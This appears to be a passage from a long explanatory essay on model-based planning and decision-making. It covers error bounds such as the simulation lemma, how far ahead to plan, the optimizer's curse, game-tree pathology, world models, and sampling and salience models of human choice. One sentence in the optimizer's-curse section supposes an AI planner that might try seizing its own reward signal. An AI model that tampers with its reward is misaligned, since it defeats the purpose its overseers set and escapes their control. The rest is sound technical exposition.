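The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 while studying how agents should explore. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each state. The lemma limits the gap between the return that a model predicts for a policy and the return that the policy would really bring. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is

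$$\left|V^{\pi}(s)-\hat V^{\pi}(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

- $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the true expected return from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$, and $\hat V^{\pi}(s)$ is the model's prediction of it.
- $\gamma$ is the discount rate.
- $\epsilon_R$ is the model's largest error about the immediate reward.
- $\epsilon_P$ is its largest error about the next state, measured as total variation distance, which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. If a door opens 70% of the time and the model predicts 69%, the distance is 0.01.

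*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) has an extra 2 in the second denominator because it adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. That sum counts any misplaced probability twice, so the two versions agree.

Small errors can cause large losses because of the square in the second term. A wrong prediction misplaces up to $\epsilon_P$ of the probability, and landing in the wrong state can reduce the return by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible return. The same error can recur at each step, and about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps count.

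One example is a model that predicts rewards perfectly and has a transition error of 0.001. Lobel and Parr derived a tighter limit and proved that lowering it further requires extra assumptions.

| Discount rate | Highest possible return | Value error, simulation lemma | Value error, tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | at most 0.09 | at most 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 100 | at most 9.9 | at most 9.0 |
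| 0.999 | 1,000 | at most 999 | at most 500 |

An error of one part in a thousand in the model matters little for an agent that looks about 10 steps ahead, but it can remove half of the predicted return for one that looks 1,000 steps ahead. The original lemma overstates the loss at long horizons because it assumes that the model misplaces additional probability at every step, so the total misplaced can exceed 1.

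A planner that picks the best policy according to its model loses at most twice the value error. The model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one, each by at most the value error. In the example, the lemma limits the loss to 0.18 at a discount rate of 0.9 and to 19.8 at 0.99.

These are worst-case bounds. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version with a constant twice as large, but it uses the model's average error over the states and actions that the policy would visit in the model, instead of the model's largest error. For example, a robot's inaccurate map of the basement doesn't reduce its reward if its plans never take it there.

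Suppose the can-collecting robot could work forever in the cafeteria for 1 point per step, or in the library for 0.95. Its map contains one mistake, a 0.1% chance at each step that the cafeteria will close for good. At a discount rate of 0.99, the cafeteria is worth 100 points, but the robot calculates $1/(1-0.99\times0.999)$, which is about 91. The library is worth 95, so the robot goes there and gives up 5 points. This example adapts the pair of worlds that Lobel and Parr used to prove their limit. They point out that a discount works like a chance that everything stops at the next step, and the mistake in the map adds to that chance.

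### Looking less far ahead can pay

Suppose the robot plans with a discount rate of 0.9, while its owner still judges the result at 0.99. With the same faulty map, it values the cafeteria at 9.91 and the library at 9.5, so it chooses the cafeteria and earns the full 100. The short-sighted robot earns more than the far-sighted one because the map's error has less time to add up.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain why this happens more generally when an agent learns its model from limited data. They compare planning with a long horizon to fitting a curve with many adjustable parts, which will follow the noise in a small set of points. The planner can choose among many policies, some of which look good only because of accidents in the data. With a discount rate of zero, the planner takes the highest immediate reward,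 so only one policy can be optimal, barring ties. As the rate rises, the set of policies that could be optimal under some possible model grows and never shrinks.

Their limit on the loss has two parts. Let $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ be the discount rate by which the owner judges the agent, and $\gamma$ the rate with which it plans:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

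Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward, $n$ is how many times the agent has tried each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which is zero when the agent plans with the owner's rate. The second is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model, which grows with the horizon. Four times as much data halves the second term but doesn't change the first, so the best horizon gets longer as the model improves.

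The formula is almost useless as a guarantee. For a robot that plans with a discount rate of 0.9 but is judged at 0.99, the first term alone allows a loss of 90 points out of 100. The formula only suggests that some middle horizon will do best, and the support for that comes from simulations. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave planners 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of experience in each. The owner's discount rate was 0.99, but the planning rate that lost the least reward was well below that on average. In almost every world, more experience went with a longer best horizon.

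They found the same pattern in a planner whose simulator was accurate. It sampled possible futures in a task called RockSample, which was too large to search completely. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples per decision, a middle planning depth always earned the most reward, and that depth increased with the number of samples. The errors here were in the sum rather than the model, since a fixed number of samples covers a deep tree less thoroughly than a shallow one.

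Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend the theory to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Their results suggest that a short horizon may be especially useful for such agents. *HaM-World* (2026) also reports that an intermediate horizon works best for a learned world model. So an agent that plans only a few steps ahead may be making good use of a poor model. Lengthening its horizon without improving the model would make it try to count more of the future reward, but it might collect less.

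### The best-looking plan is overrated

The simulation lemma deals with one policy at a time. A planner compares many policies and chooses the one with the highest estimate, which introduces another error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option yields less than its estimate on average, even when the estimate of each option is right on average. This happens because overestimating an option makes the planner more likely to choose it.

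In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces, every option is truly worth zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The expected estimate of the best-looking of $n$ options is then

$$\int v\; n\,F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\,dv$$

where $F(v)$ is the chance that a single estimate falls below $v$ and $f(v)$ is its probability density. The result is 0.85 for 3 options, 1.54 for 10 and about 3.2 for 1,000. A planner that considers 1,000 worthless plans will typically find one that looks more than three standard deviations better than it is.

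The proof for unequal options compares the winner with the truly best option. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The planner therefore overrates the winner by at least as much as it overrates the best option. Its error on the best option averages zero, so on average it does not underrate the winner.

Overrating a plan is different from choosing a bad one. In the example, the planner badly overrates the winner but loses nothing by taking it, because all the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. In their corrected 2007 results, the planner picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 when $\Delta=1$. When $\Delta=3$, the figures are 98% and 0.07. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, treats overestimating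 the winner and picking the wrong one as separate problems, and finds that the best correction depends on which the decision-maker cares about.

The curse reduces reward when a planner knows some plans better than others. For example, a robot might have a familiar plan, which it correctly values at 1, and some untested plans that are all worth 0 but whose estimates have errors of the kind described above. The chance that at least one untested plan looks better than the familiar one is about 40% with 3 untested plans and 82% with 10. If the robot always chooses the plan with the highest estimate, considering 10 untested plans instead of 3 lowers its average reward from about 0.60 to 0.18.

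Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior expectation. Suppose a robot expects untested plans to be worth about 0 and assumes that their true values vary about as much as its errors do. It should then halve each estimate. An untested plan now needs an estimate above 2 to beat the familiar one, and with 10 such plans, at least one gets there about 21% of the time. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities for this correction. A hierarchical model can estimate some of them from how much the options vary as a group. According to a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler and a paper published a year later both used such models.

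Herd's approximation error makes people underrate a large reward, whereas the optimiser's curse makes a planner overrate whatever it chooses, especially the schemes it knows least about. An untested way of seizing the reward signal is one such scheme, so a signal planner that corrected its estimates properly could become less inclined to try it. When people imagine only a few outcomes, their errors depend on how they sample those outcomes.

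### When deeper search makes worse moves

A game program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a certain number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a rough evaluation function, and works backwards. It assumes that on each turn it will pick the best move for itself and its opponent will pick the move that is worst for the program. Programmers call this minimax search. Looking deeper seems certain to help, since the program considers more of what could happen.

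Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that searching deeper makes a program choose worse moves in an infinite class of games. In these games, every position is a forced win for one side, and wherever a choice matters, $m$ of the moves keep the win and $n$ lose it. Unless the program can search to the end of the game, its chance of choosing correctly approaches $m/(m+n)$ as it searches deeper, which is the same as choosing at random. The theorem covers almost every possible evaluation function and all but finitely many combinations of $m$ and $n$.

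Suppose a game-playing program always has two moves and, where the choice matters, exactly one is right. Its evaluation function labels each position as won or lost and is wrong one time in ten, with errors independent across positions. If both moves receive the same label, the program picks one at random. Looking one move ahead, it chooses correctly 90% of the time. Looking two to seven moves ahead lowers this to 86%, 83%, 77%, 73%, 67% and 64% respectively.

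The trouble comes from repeatedly taking best and worst cases. A single false "won" among the program's own options is enough to make a lost position look won, and a single false "lost" among the opponent's replies is enough to make a won position look lost. The two moves get the same label 18% of the time at a depth of one and 46% of the time at a depth of seven. Nau explains the theorem by saying that as the search deepens, all the moves increasingly receive the same score, so the program has to choose among them at random.

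The theorem assumes that the errors are independent, the game tree is regular, and the search stops before the end of the game. Nau saw no sign of the effect in chess or checkers, where other factors appeared to override it. One such factor is that neighbouring positions resemble each other, so a good move tends to lead to many good positions. Similarly, a player who is a queen down will probably still be a queen down two moves later. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) describes a model with real-valued scores in which modelling the evaluation errors suitably was enough to remove the pathology.

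Looking ahead can lead to worse moves in real games, though not often enough to ruin play overall. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found this in two chess endgames, in a modified version of the board game kalah and in the 8-puzzle, a single-player sliding-tile puzzle, so the effect doesn't require an opponent. In their simulations, it was worst when there were many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions differed widely in value, and when the evaluation function could give only a few different scores. *Thinking Too Much* examines the same problem in programs that find paths across maps from commercial computer games.

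Modern game programs often use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play and averages their results. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) proved that this method can also get worse with more search, even if its evaluation function makes no errors. The paper studied games in which every wrong move loses. If the program spreads its samples evenly, its average includes blunders that a good player would avoid, and after enough moves the share of wins is about the same from a won position as from a lost one.

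Nguyen and Ramanujan's proof requires an extreme value of the parameter that controls how much the program tries moves that look bad. For a search of 1,000 positions, the parameter must be about 8,500, although the results being averaged lie between −1 and 1. At that value the program hardly uses what it has learned about the moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan also report pathological behaviour in experiments on a range of artificial games, which matters more for practice than the theorem does.

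### What success on many goals implies about the model

So far, this section has described how the quality of the model or the search affects the reward obtained. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reason in the other direction. They prove that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

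Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses actions. It has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. The number $n$ is the largest number of subgoals in a row for which this holds. From the agent's choices alone, a researcher can then work out the probability $P$ of each transition between states with an error of at most

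$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. For example, the agent might have to commit at the start either to opening a door more than 60 times in 100 attempts or to opening it at most 60 times. A competent agent will usually commit to whichever is more likely. The researcher learns roughly how often the door opens by changing the number 60 and noting where the agent switches.

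If an agent is at least half as successful as the best possible one, and a transition happens half the time, the error is at most $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. This is 0.1 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.01 for goals with 10,001. Guaranteeing the accuracy of 0.001 used in the simulation lemma would take about a million subgoals. The guarantee improves much faster for agents that almost never fail, but it is weak for a mediocre agent with short goals.

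Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A second theorem covers agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be perfect at its task even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices, so it does not need a model.

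The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes the same claim for agents that see only part of it.

The result supports the idea that competence and accurate prediction go together, but it has little bearing on reward. Richens and colleagues define the environment without a reward function, and someone outside the agent supplies each goal. An agent that passes their test on a thousand goals may have no preference among them when left alone. The theorem applies to both state planners and signal planners. It also requires success at many goals, so an agent trained on one reward, like the can-collecting robot that runs on habit, may earn the maximum while knowing very little about its environment. The proof establishes only that the policy contains the information,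 and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan.

### When accuracy and reward rise together

Greater accuracy brings more reward only when it leads the agent to choose a better plan. In the earlier example, the robot valued two routes at 15 and 9 points when they were really worth 10 and 8. A partial improvement in the map might lower the first estimate to 8.9 and leave the second at 9. The largest error would fall from 5 to 1.1, but the robot would now take the worse route and lose 2 points. Once every error is smaller than 1, half the real difference between the routes, the robot is certain to choose correctly. Further accuracy improves its forecast without increasing its reward.

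The kind of error matters as much as its size. If a robot overestimates the number of cans in every room by the same amount, its ranking of equally long plans doesn't change. Smith and Winkler similarly point out that a shared mistaken assumption, such as the amount of oil in a field that a company could develop in several ways, reduces the optimiser's curse because it raises the estimates for all the options together. To gain more reward, a planner needs better estimates of the differences between the plans it might choose. A general score for predictive accuracy may not measure this. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), for instance, the model that best predicted a single step was the worst of three at planning over a long distance.

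A longer horizon increases the reward obtained if the model improves or the number of samples grows enough to support it. The planner can check this without knowing the true model. To choose a discount rate, Jiang and colleagues split the agent's experience into three parts, planned with a model learned from two of them and scored the plan in a model learned from the third. The chosen rate did nearly as well as the best fixed rate at every amount of data, though the scores are somewhat biased when data are scarce. Deeper search also increases the reward if the scores at the edge of the search still distinguish good moves from bad ones, or if the search reaches the end of the game.

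The benefit of looking further ahead also depends on the environment. With an accurate model, looking further ahead can't hurt by the planner's own measure, but *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, shows that features of the problem limit how much a short-sighted planner loses. If actions barely influence which state comes next, considering later states brings little gain. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose present suggestions don't affect how users respond to later ones, so it can safely choose each suggestion for its immediate reward. Foresight helps most when an early action determines whether large rewards are available much later, but that is also when a planner most needs its model to stay accurate over many steps.

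## Deciding from a few imagined outcomes: models of sampling and salience

Herd treats people's rough averaging of a few salient outcomes as an error that greater ability removes. Psychologists and economists have built exact models of this kind of decision-making, which we can use to work out what a cleverer or more patient person would get right. Imagining more outcomes corrects some distortions but not others, and it can make a choice worse.

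### Why a handful of ordinary samples is dangerous

Decision theorists use the word utility for how much a person values an outcome. Expected utility is a probability-weighted average, like expected return. Real choices have too many outcomes for anyone to do the whole sum. A person can estimate it by imagining $s$ outcomes, $o_1$ to $o_s$, each as often as its probability warrants, and averaging their utilities:

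$$\hat U=\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}u(o_i)$$

In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu call this representative sampling. Its estimates are right on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong if one outcome is rare but extremely good or bad. In Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, for example, playing brings a five in six chance of a thrill, worth +1, and a one in six chance of death, which Lieder and colleagues value at minus one billion. Someone who imagines only one outcome will usually imagine the thrill and play. They would have to imagine 51 outcomes to refuse at least 99.99% of the time.

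Russian roulette is an easy case because death is fairly likely. Riding a motorcycle without a helmet might carry a one in a million chance of the same disaster, which makes the expected utility of the ride about −1,000. A rider would have to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have an even chance of picturing the crash at least once.

More samples would remove this error, as Herd's argument requires, but no one has time to imagine 700,000 outcomes. Lieder and colleagues therefore asked which few outcomes a person should imagine.

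### Imagining extremes more often, and correcting for it

Their answer adapts importance sampling, a statistical method that draws outcomes from a distribution $q$ other than their true probabilities $p$, then multiplies each one's influence by $p/q$ to compensate. Any $q$ that covers the possible outcomes gives the right answer eventually, but a well-chosen $q$ gets close with few samples.

The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. As the number of samples $s$ grows, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to $1/s^2$ and the variance only in proportion to $1/s$, so Lieder and colleagues looked for the $q$ with the smallest variance. That variance is approximately

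$$\frac{1}{s}\int\frac{p(o)^2}{q(o)}\,\big(u(o)-E[u]\big)^2\,do$$

where $E[u]$ is the true expected utility. The $q$ that minimises it is proportional to $p(o)\,|u(o)-E[u]|$. So the best plan is to imagine an outcome in proportion to its probability times its distance from the average.

The difficulty is that $E[u]$ is the very thing the person is trying to find out. Lieder and colleagues replace it with $\bar u$, the average utility of outcomes in similar past situations, which the brain's dopamine system appears to track. This gives utility-weighted sampling:

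$$\tilde q(o)\propto p(o)\,|u(o)-\bar u| \qquad\qquad \hat U=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,u(o_j)}{\sum_j w_j},\quad w_j=\frac{1}{|u(o_j)-\bar u|}$$

The first formula determines how often each outcome comes to mind. The second is a weighted average that gives an outcome less weight the more its extremity raised its chance of coming to mind.

In Russian roulette, with $\bar u$ set to zero, the first outcome a person imagines is death more than 99.99% of the time, so one sample is enough for them to refuse. The resulting estimate is about minus one billion, six times as bad as the true expected utility of about minus 167 million. This error is larger than one representative sample would give on average, but sampling this way leads to the right choice far more reliably. An agent can therefore obtain more of what it values, the first sense of "more strictly", while estimating expected utility less accurately,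 the second sense.

If $\bar u$ is zero, a person can decide without doing any division, by counting whether more of the imagined outcomes were good or bad, because only that determines the sign of the estimate. To choose between two options in Lieder and colleagues' model, the person imagines the outcomes of both and counts how often each is better. In one of their examples, the choice is between \$1 for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning \$99 and a 90% chance of losing \$1. The gamble is worth \$9 on average. Winning makes a much bigger difference than losing, so it comes to mind about 84% of the time, and a person who imagines just two outcomes takes the gamble about 84% of the time. Someone who averaged two representative samples would take it only 19% of the time.

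The brain could sample this way without calculating any probabilities. Lieder and colleagues suggest that an experience leaves a stronger memory the more its reward differs from what the person expected. A gambler who has lost \$1 1,345 times and won \$1,000 once has many faint memories of losing and one strong memory of winning, so the two results might come to mind about equally often.

### One loss against a thousand good days

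In an invented example loosely modelled on the experience machine, an offer would give a woman 1,000 good days worth +1 each, but she would have to leave her family behind, a loss of −300. The total is +700, and the mean of the 1,001 items is about +0.7, so by her own valuation she should accept. The arithmetic is the same whether the −300 is a forecast of reward or a measure of something else she values.

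Suppose she imagines outcomes in the way that minimises variance. A good day is 0.3 away from the mean and the loss is 300.7 away. There are 1,000 good days, so their combined pull is about 300, the same as that of the loss, and she imagines the loss half the time. If she then takes a plain average, she gets

$$\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times(-300)=-149.5$$

If she reweights the same samples, each good day counts 1,000 times as much as the loss, because the loss is 1,000 times as far from the mean:

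$$\frac{1000\times 1+1\times(-300)}{1001}\approx +0.7$$

With few samples, luck decides how often the loss comes up, so the table gives the average estimate and the chance that she accepts.

| Outcomes imagined | Plain average: mean estimate | Plain average: chance of accepting | Reweighted: mean estimate | Reweighted: chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −149.5 | 50% | −149.5 | 50% |
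| 2 | −149.5 | 25% | −74.4 | 75% |
| 5 | −149.5 | 3% | −8.8 | 81% |
| 10 | −149.5 | 0.1% | +0.3 | 95% |
| 20 | −149.5 | under 0.001% | +0.7 | 99% |

Thinking for longer helps her if she reweights the samples, but makes her decision worse if she takes a plain average. This is because one imagined loss outweighs nearly 300 imagined good days, and each further sample is another chance for the loss to appear. Drawing a thousand samples would only make her more confident in an estimate of −149.5.

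Whether greater ability shrinks the error, as Herd claims, therefore depends on which ability improves. Imagining outcomes faster corrects the errors that come from small samples, but not the bias in an uncorrected average. To avoid that bias, she has to realise that the loss comes to mind far more often than its share of the outcomes justifies, or stop sampling and subtract 300 from 1,000 on paper. A clever person might think of either remedy, but neither follows from predicting each outcome more vividly or in more detail.

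In this example, ten representative samples would miss the loss 99% of the time and lead her to accept, which is correct. But if the loss were −3,000, the offer would be worth −2,000 in total, and she would still miss the loss 99% of the time and accept. The reweighted method with ten samples gives the right answer about 95% of the time in both cases. Over-representing extremes therefore makes her slightly less likely to choose correctly when the rare loss is tolerable but much more likely to when it isn't, which is why Lieder and colleagues regard it as the best use of limited time.

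### How well utility-weighted sampling fits people

If extreme events come to mind too often, people should overestimate how common they are. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, and to rate how extreme the events were. Among the 78 who passed the attention checks, the more extreme an event seemed, the more they overestimated its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and were nearly right about headaches. But most of the extreme events were also rare, and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons. Stronger evidence for the model comes from experiments in which people remembered extreme outcomes better than equally frequent moderate ones.

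Lieder and colleagues also tested utility-weighted sampling on data from the Technion choice prediction tournament, a competition to predict people's choices between gambles. They used one set of problems to estimate how many outcomes people imagine, how noisy their valuations are, and how often they choose at random. They then predicted choices on 60 new problems, and the correlation between predicted and actual choice rates was 0.88. The mean squared error was 0.027, against 0.084 for cumulative prospect theory, a standard model in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. But prospect theory correctly predicted which option most people preferred in 93% of problems, against 87% for utility-weighted sampling, and a version of prospect theory with random variation had less than half the error of utility-weighted sampling.

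With the same three numbers, the model reproduces some well-known inconsistencies. People buy lottery tickets, which are bets on unlikely events, but also buy insurance to avoid such bets. In the model, the jackpot and the catastrophe both come to mind too often. People also put a higher price on a risky gamble than on a safe one and then choose the safe one. In the model, a person pricing a single gamble treats outcomes far from zero as extreme, while a person choosing between two gambles treats cases where they pay very different amounts as extreme. Real people are inconsistent between pricing and choosing almost half the time. About 42% of simulated people reversed their preference, two-thirds of them in the direction that is usual among real people.

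A version of the model that learns from experience predicted people's preferred option in 90% of the tournament's repeated-choice problems. Its error was not significantly larger than that of the tournament's best model, though a model published later did better.

The model doesn't explain why people's preference between two gambles can change when the probabilities of winning shrink in the same proportion, or why some people prefer gamble A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the experiments that Lieder and colleagues examined, it wrongly predicted that people would always choose the gamble with the higher expected value. The researchers conclude that people also distort probabilities in a way that doesn't depend on how extreme the outcome is.

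A single idea accounts moderately well for a wide range of behaviour, though specialised models fit particular tasks better. This is decent evidence that people give extra weight to extreme outcomes, but weaker evidence that they correct for this extra weight as the formula requires, because the tournament measured what people chose and not what they imagined.

The model also predicts that thinking more can strengthen a bias, even in someone who samples and counts as the theory recommends. Someone might choose between \$1 for sure and a 1% chance of \$100, which are worth the same on average. According to the model, the person imagines winning and losing equally often. Losing the gamble is only \$1 worse than taking the sure dollar, so noise in the person's valuation makes a loss look like a gain about 48% of the time. Noise almost never makes winning look bad. If the person imagines one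 win and one loss, there is a 48% chance that this mistake tips the count towards the gamble. With five of each, there is a 96% chance that at least one loss looks like a gain. Lieder and colleagues infer that higher stakes, by making people think more, should make their attitudes to risk less consistent in choices like this. The bias costs no expected money here, because the options are equally good.

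### Salience without sampling

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, explain many of the same choices without any sampling. They assume that a person sees every possible outcome and knows its probability, but gives too much weight to the outcomes that stand out. What makes an outcome stand out is the contrast between the available options. If one option pays $x$ and the other pays $y$ in the same circumstances, those circumstances have a salience of, for example,

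$$\sigma(x,y)=\frac{|x-y|}{|x|+|y|+\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is a small positive number. Salience rises with the difference between the payments. It falls as both payments get larger, in the way that a candle is less noticeable in a bright room.

The person then ranks the possible circumstances from the most salient, with rank 1, to the least. Each probability $\pi$ is multiplied by $\delta$ raised to the power of its rank $k$, and the results are rescaled to add up to one:

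$$\text{weight}_k=\frac{\delta^{k}\,\pi_k}{\sum_r \delta^{r}\,\pi_r}$$

If $\delta$ is 1, the weights equal the true probabilities. As $\delta$ approaches 0, the person considers only the most salient circumstances. Bordalo and colleagues use $\delta = 0.7$ and $\theta = 0.1$ as reference values.

One of the two choices in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky decisions, shows how this works. People choose between \$2,400 for sure and a lottery with a 33% chance of \$2,500, a 66% chance of \$2,400, and a 1% chance of nothing.

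| Lottery pays | Sure option pays | Probability | Salience | Rank | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$0 | \$2,400 | 1% | 1.00 | 1 | 1.8% |
| \$2,500 | \$2,400 | 33% | 0.02 | 2 | 40.9% |
| \$2,400 | \$2,400 | 66% | 0 | 3 | 57.3% |

The lottery is worth \$2,409 with the true probabilities but seems to be worth about \$2,398 with the distorted weights, so the person takes the sure \$2,400, as most people do.

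The other half of the paradox removes the 66% chance of \$2,400 from both options, leaving a 33% chance of \$2,500 or a 34% chance of \$2,400. Most people now prefer the riskier option, although expected utility theory implies that removing the same chance from both options should not change their preference. In salience theory, people switch because both options can now pay nothing, so that possibility no longer sets the riskier option apart. The most salient case is now the one in which the riskier option pays \$2,500 and the other pays nothing.

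In their own experiments, Bordalo and colleagues offered people a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with the same average value. The gamble's worse outcome was \$20 less than the sure sum. When the gamble had a 5% chance of winning, 80% of people refused it if the sure sum was \$20, but 65% took it if the sure sum was \$2,100. The theory predicts a shift in this direction because dropping from \$20 to nothing is a more striking change than dropping from \$2,100 to \$2,080. Bordalo and colleagues describe these results as broadly consistent with the theory, not as a formal test of it.

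More computation doesn't help a person of this kind. She already considers every outcome, and calculating the weighted sum more precisely wouldn't correct her answer. Describing the problem differently may help. When Bordalo and colleagues presented the Allais choices in a table that showed the circumstances in which both options paid the same amount, about 80% of people chose consistently and the usual pattern of reversals disappeared. A cleverer person might draw such a table without help.

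Bordalo and colleagues interpret the strength of the distortion as a proxy for how many aspects of a choice a person can attend to, for mental load, "or simply intelligence". If intelligent people have a $\delta$ closer to 1, then Herd is right that ability reduces the distortion, but it does so by changing how they distribute attention. The choices described here do not establish that intelligent people have a $\delta$ closer to 1, so this remains an assumption.

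Salience of this strength would not explain why the woman refuses the invented offer. Compared with an alternative worth 0, a good day has a salience of 0.91 and the loss has a salience of almost exactly 1, so the loss gets the first rank. With a $\delta$ of 0.7, the offer seems to be worth

$$\frac{0.49\times1000-0.7\times300}{0.49\times1000+0.7}\approx+0.57$$

This is less than the true +0.7, but she still accepts. Without an extra dislike of losses, she would refuse only if $\delta$ were below 0.3. Herd's mechanism could reverse a choice this favourable only if vivid outcomes distorted it much more than they do in the reference version of salience theory. A plain average of utility-weighted samples would reverse it, but that is a much cruder procedure.

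### The ideal reasoner also approximates

Resource rationality, the approach behind utility-weighted sampling, distinguishes being rational from being capable, whereas Herd writes of a person who is more rational and more capable as though the two went together. A resource-rational person uses whichever procedure gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort of thinking. Researchers who take this approach first specify the problem the mind has to solve and its limited resources for solving it. They then derive the best procedure given those resources, compare it with what people do, and revise their assumptions.

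By this standard, a person who refuses Russian roulette after imagining one death makes no mistake, even though their estimate of the danger is six times too high. A more rational person with the same limits would do the same. Lieder and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two kinds of rationality, in which people accept less accurate beliefs about how often things happen in return for better actions. A person who could imagine outcomes faster would usually make smaller errors, but some error would always remain in finite time. So the part of Herd's claim about capability can still hold, but the part about rationality needs a different argument.

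Resource rationality doesn't justify taking a plain average in the invented offer, because the woman who does so decides worse than the woman who reweights, using the same samples. This creates a problem for Herd's explanation whether or not people correct for the extremes they imagine. If they do, salience should seldom make them refuse a good offer after they have imagined ten or twenty outcomes, and Lieder and colleagues report signs that people imagine more outcomes when the stakes are high. If they don't, they are making a real mistake, but thinking longer in the same way won't correct it. His explanation works best for people who make a major decision after imagining two or three outcomes, or who become better at correcting for extremes as they become more capable.

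A more general objection to resource rationality is that it can make almost any bias look sensible. If people overreact to disasters, a theorist can propose a limit on memory, a penalty for mental effort or a way of valuing outcomes that makes the overreaction optimal. The fits described above partly support this objection. The estimated number of imagined outcomes ranges from 1 to 10, depending on the experiment and the version of the model. For one game with payoffs between −40 and +40 points, the best-fitting version implied that players began by expecting an average of 560. Lieder and colleagues also admit that they chose their formula for utility partly because it was the simplest version of an existing theory that captured their findings.

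Part of the reply is that the model can fail. Lieder and colleagues fitted it to one set of choices and tested it on another, and they report patterns that it gets wrong. They concede the rest of the objection, which is that nobody had measured the limits independently, and that imagining an outcome might take so little time or effort that people ought to do more of it and be much less biased. Their results therefore show only that the biases could be resource-rational in principle. They propose measuring how long it takes to imagine one outcome, and using that to predict how much bias should remain when people have more time or a larger incentive to be right. If people stayed more biased than predicted, limited time would not fully explain their bias.

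## Laboratory experiments on how people plan and imagine

Some experiments use games in which habit and prediction lead to different moves. They test Herd's first premise, that people decide by prediction, and whether predicting earns people more. Other experiments study which outcomes people examine, imagine or remember before they choose. These bear on his claim that salience makes people miscalculate.

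### A game that separates planning from habit

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the best-known of these games, the two-step task. On each turn, the player picks one of two symbols, and the computer then shows one of two coloured screens, say pink or blue. The left symbol leads to pink 70% of the time and to blue 30%, and the right symbol does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. The payout chances drift slowly during the game, so the player has to keep learning.

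The most informative turns are those on which something unlikely happens. Suppose a player chooses left, lands on blue against the odds, and wins. A model-free player tends to choose left again, because a win followed that choice. A model-based player notices that blue has turned out well and that the right symbol is the better way to get there, so she switches. Her values for the two first choices are

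$$Q_{\text{MB}}(\text{left})=0.7\,V_{\text{pink}}+0.3\,V_{\text{blue}}\qquad\qquad Q_{\text{MB}}(\text{right})=0.3\,V_{\text{pink}}+0.7\,V_{\text{blue}}$$

where $V$ is her estimate of the chance of winning with the best symbol on that screen. If the win raises $V_{\text{blue}}$ from 0.50 to 0.60 and $V_{\text{pink}}$ stays at 0.50, left is now worth 0.53 to her and right is worth 0.57.

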